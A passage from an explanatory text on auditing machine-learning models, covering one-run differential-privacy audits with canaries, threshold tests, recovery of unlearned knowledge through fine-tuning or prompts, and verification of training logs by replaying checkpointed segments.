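4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
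5. Count the correct guesses and calculate a lower bound on ε.

The canaries left out of training take the place of reference models. Because an independent coin toss decides whether each canary is included, each one is almost a separate experiment, although all of them share one run.

If the training procedure meets its guarantee with δ = 0, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The number of correct guesses is then no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently correct with that probability. If an auditor gets 80 of 100 guesses right, the estimate of ε is ln(80/20), or 1.39, and the lower bound at 95% confidence is just under 1. Even getting all 100 guesses right would give a lower bound of only about 3.5, so an auditor needs more canaries to detect a larger ε.

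In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 for a procedure with a proven upper limit of 4. They could observe the weights throughout training, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Auditors who see only a model's outputs get weaker results. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits of this kind can understate the real risk.

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that some privacy failures remain invisible even to the best possible one-run auditor. They identify three causes:

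- **A few badly protected people.** A procedure might publish one randomly chosen record in full and hide the others. The auditor would learn everything about one canary but have to guess about the rest.
- **Rare failures.** A procedure might publish all its data in one run out of 100 and nothing otherwise. It gives no privacy guarantee at all, yet the auditor's average success rate would be only 50.5%.
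- **Interference between canaries.** A procedure might reveal only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knew about all but one of them could work out the last, but the auditor knows about none of them and can only guess.

Better canaries can reduce interference, which is the aim of *Detectability without Interference* (2026). Keinan and colleagues note that rare failures are a problem for any audit with few runs.

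A one-run audit of this kind also requires the auditor to choose the canaries before training, so an outsider cannot apply the method to a finished model. The resulting ε measures how sensitive the training procedure is to individual examples, not how often another run would refuse harmful requests or how a model would behave if trained without a whole set of documents.

### Tests with a fixed threshold

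Some audits avoid reference models by setting a fixed limit. For example, an auditor might require a model to answer fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous questions. If the aim is to keep users from getting those answers, it does not matter what a retrained model would have done. A fixed limit therefore suits many safety requirements on a deployed checkpoint.

Fixed thresholds are less suitable for showing that a developer has removed the influence of data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining modern language models from scratch takes too much computation, so researchers use indirect measures. Many fine-tune a model on a small artificial dataset and then try to unlearn part of it. Retraining is then practical because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, but results from this setting may be a poor guide to removing pre-training data.

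A model can also score low on the original answer and still answer correctly. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), researchers asked a model which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, low enough to pass a test with a threshold of 0.1, but the model's new answer still contained the word "English".

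The answer alone does not settle the matter either. A model trained without any data about the author might also guess English, since so many authors write in it. To measure how often such guesses succeed, an auditor needs a model trained without the fact, or at least a set of similar questions about authors absent from the training data.

### Can the model recover the knowledge?

A stricter test looks for knowledge that unlearning may have hidden instead of removing. The auditor either fine-tunes the model briefly or searches for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. In earlier research, unlearning had reduced a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from outside the forget set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

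Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that testing an unlearned model by fine-tuning it may teach it the answers. They fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors, then tested it on questions about others. The model predated these authors, so it served as a reference model that had never seen the data. Its accuracy on the new questions still rose substantially, apparently because the questions shared patterns that gave away some of the answers. An auditor who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might have wrongly concluded that it had kept the facts.

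Prompts can add information too. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Identifying the correct one of four answers takes 2 bits, so correctly answering 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, an automatically optimised prompt of this length could contain enough information to account for the results in earlier research, though the calculation does not prove that it did. As a further check, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test. When they gave the prompt to a model that had not, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

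The answer format also affects the score. With one optimised prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to choose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The first score suggests that much of the knowledge remains, while the second is close to guessing among four options.

These findings don't show that unlearning works. Feng and colleagues tested only a few methods, and they conclude that current tests can make unlearning look either better or worse than it is. They recommend setting and stating a limit on how much information a test may add, checking several answer formats, and treating strong evidence of memorisation after unlearning as a failure.

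The experiment with invented authors also suggests a simple control, which is to run the same test on a comparable model that never had the knowledge. If that model improves as much, the improvement is not evidence that the unlearned model kept the knowledge. Such a model may be hard to find when the knowledge is widespread in pre-training data. An auditor concerned only with misuse may still count easy recovery as a failure, whether the knowledge was hidden in the model or came from the test.

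### Replaying the training log

An auditor can also check how the developer made the model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the data in each batch, the random choices, the hardware and the software. The developer can publish a digital fingerprint of each record before the audit so that any later change can be detected. The auditor then picks random segments of the training log, reruns each one from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the checkpoint saved at its end.

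Replaying short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint, avoids much of the amplification that makes whole runs diverge, because the error resets at each checkpoint. In the earlier example of a weight near a ridge, each step multiplies a difference by about 1.4. A rounding error of 0.000001 would grow to about 0.00003 after 10 steps but to about 0.7 after 40.

The verifier must still choose a tolerance. If it is too strict, honest developers will fail because the verifier uses a different kind of GPU. If it is too loose, a dishonest developer can replace some of the data undetected. No tolerance works in cases like those Suliman and colleagues describe, where replacing one example had no more effect than rounding. Software that gives identical results on every device, such as OPEN-1B's, removes the need for a tolerance but slows training.

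Random checks detect widespread fraud more easily than a single false entry. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier replays k of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With 10,000 segments, replaying 300 takes about 3% of the computation used in the original training run. If 1% of the segments are false, the auditor has a 95% chance of detecting at least one. If the developer used Anna's photograph in only one segment and recorded a different photograph there, the chance of detecting it is 3%. Checking every segment would take as much computation as training the model again.

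The verifier also has to check both ends of the log. The starting weights should come from the recorded random-number generator, because a developer could otherwise begin with a model already trained on the forbidden data. The last checkpoint should match the deployed model, because the developer could otherwise have continued training after the log ended. If every segment passes, the log shows which procedure produced this model, but an auditor would need other runs to learn whether the same procedure usually produces a safe model.
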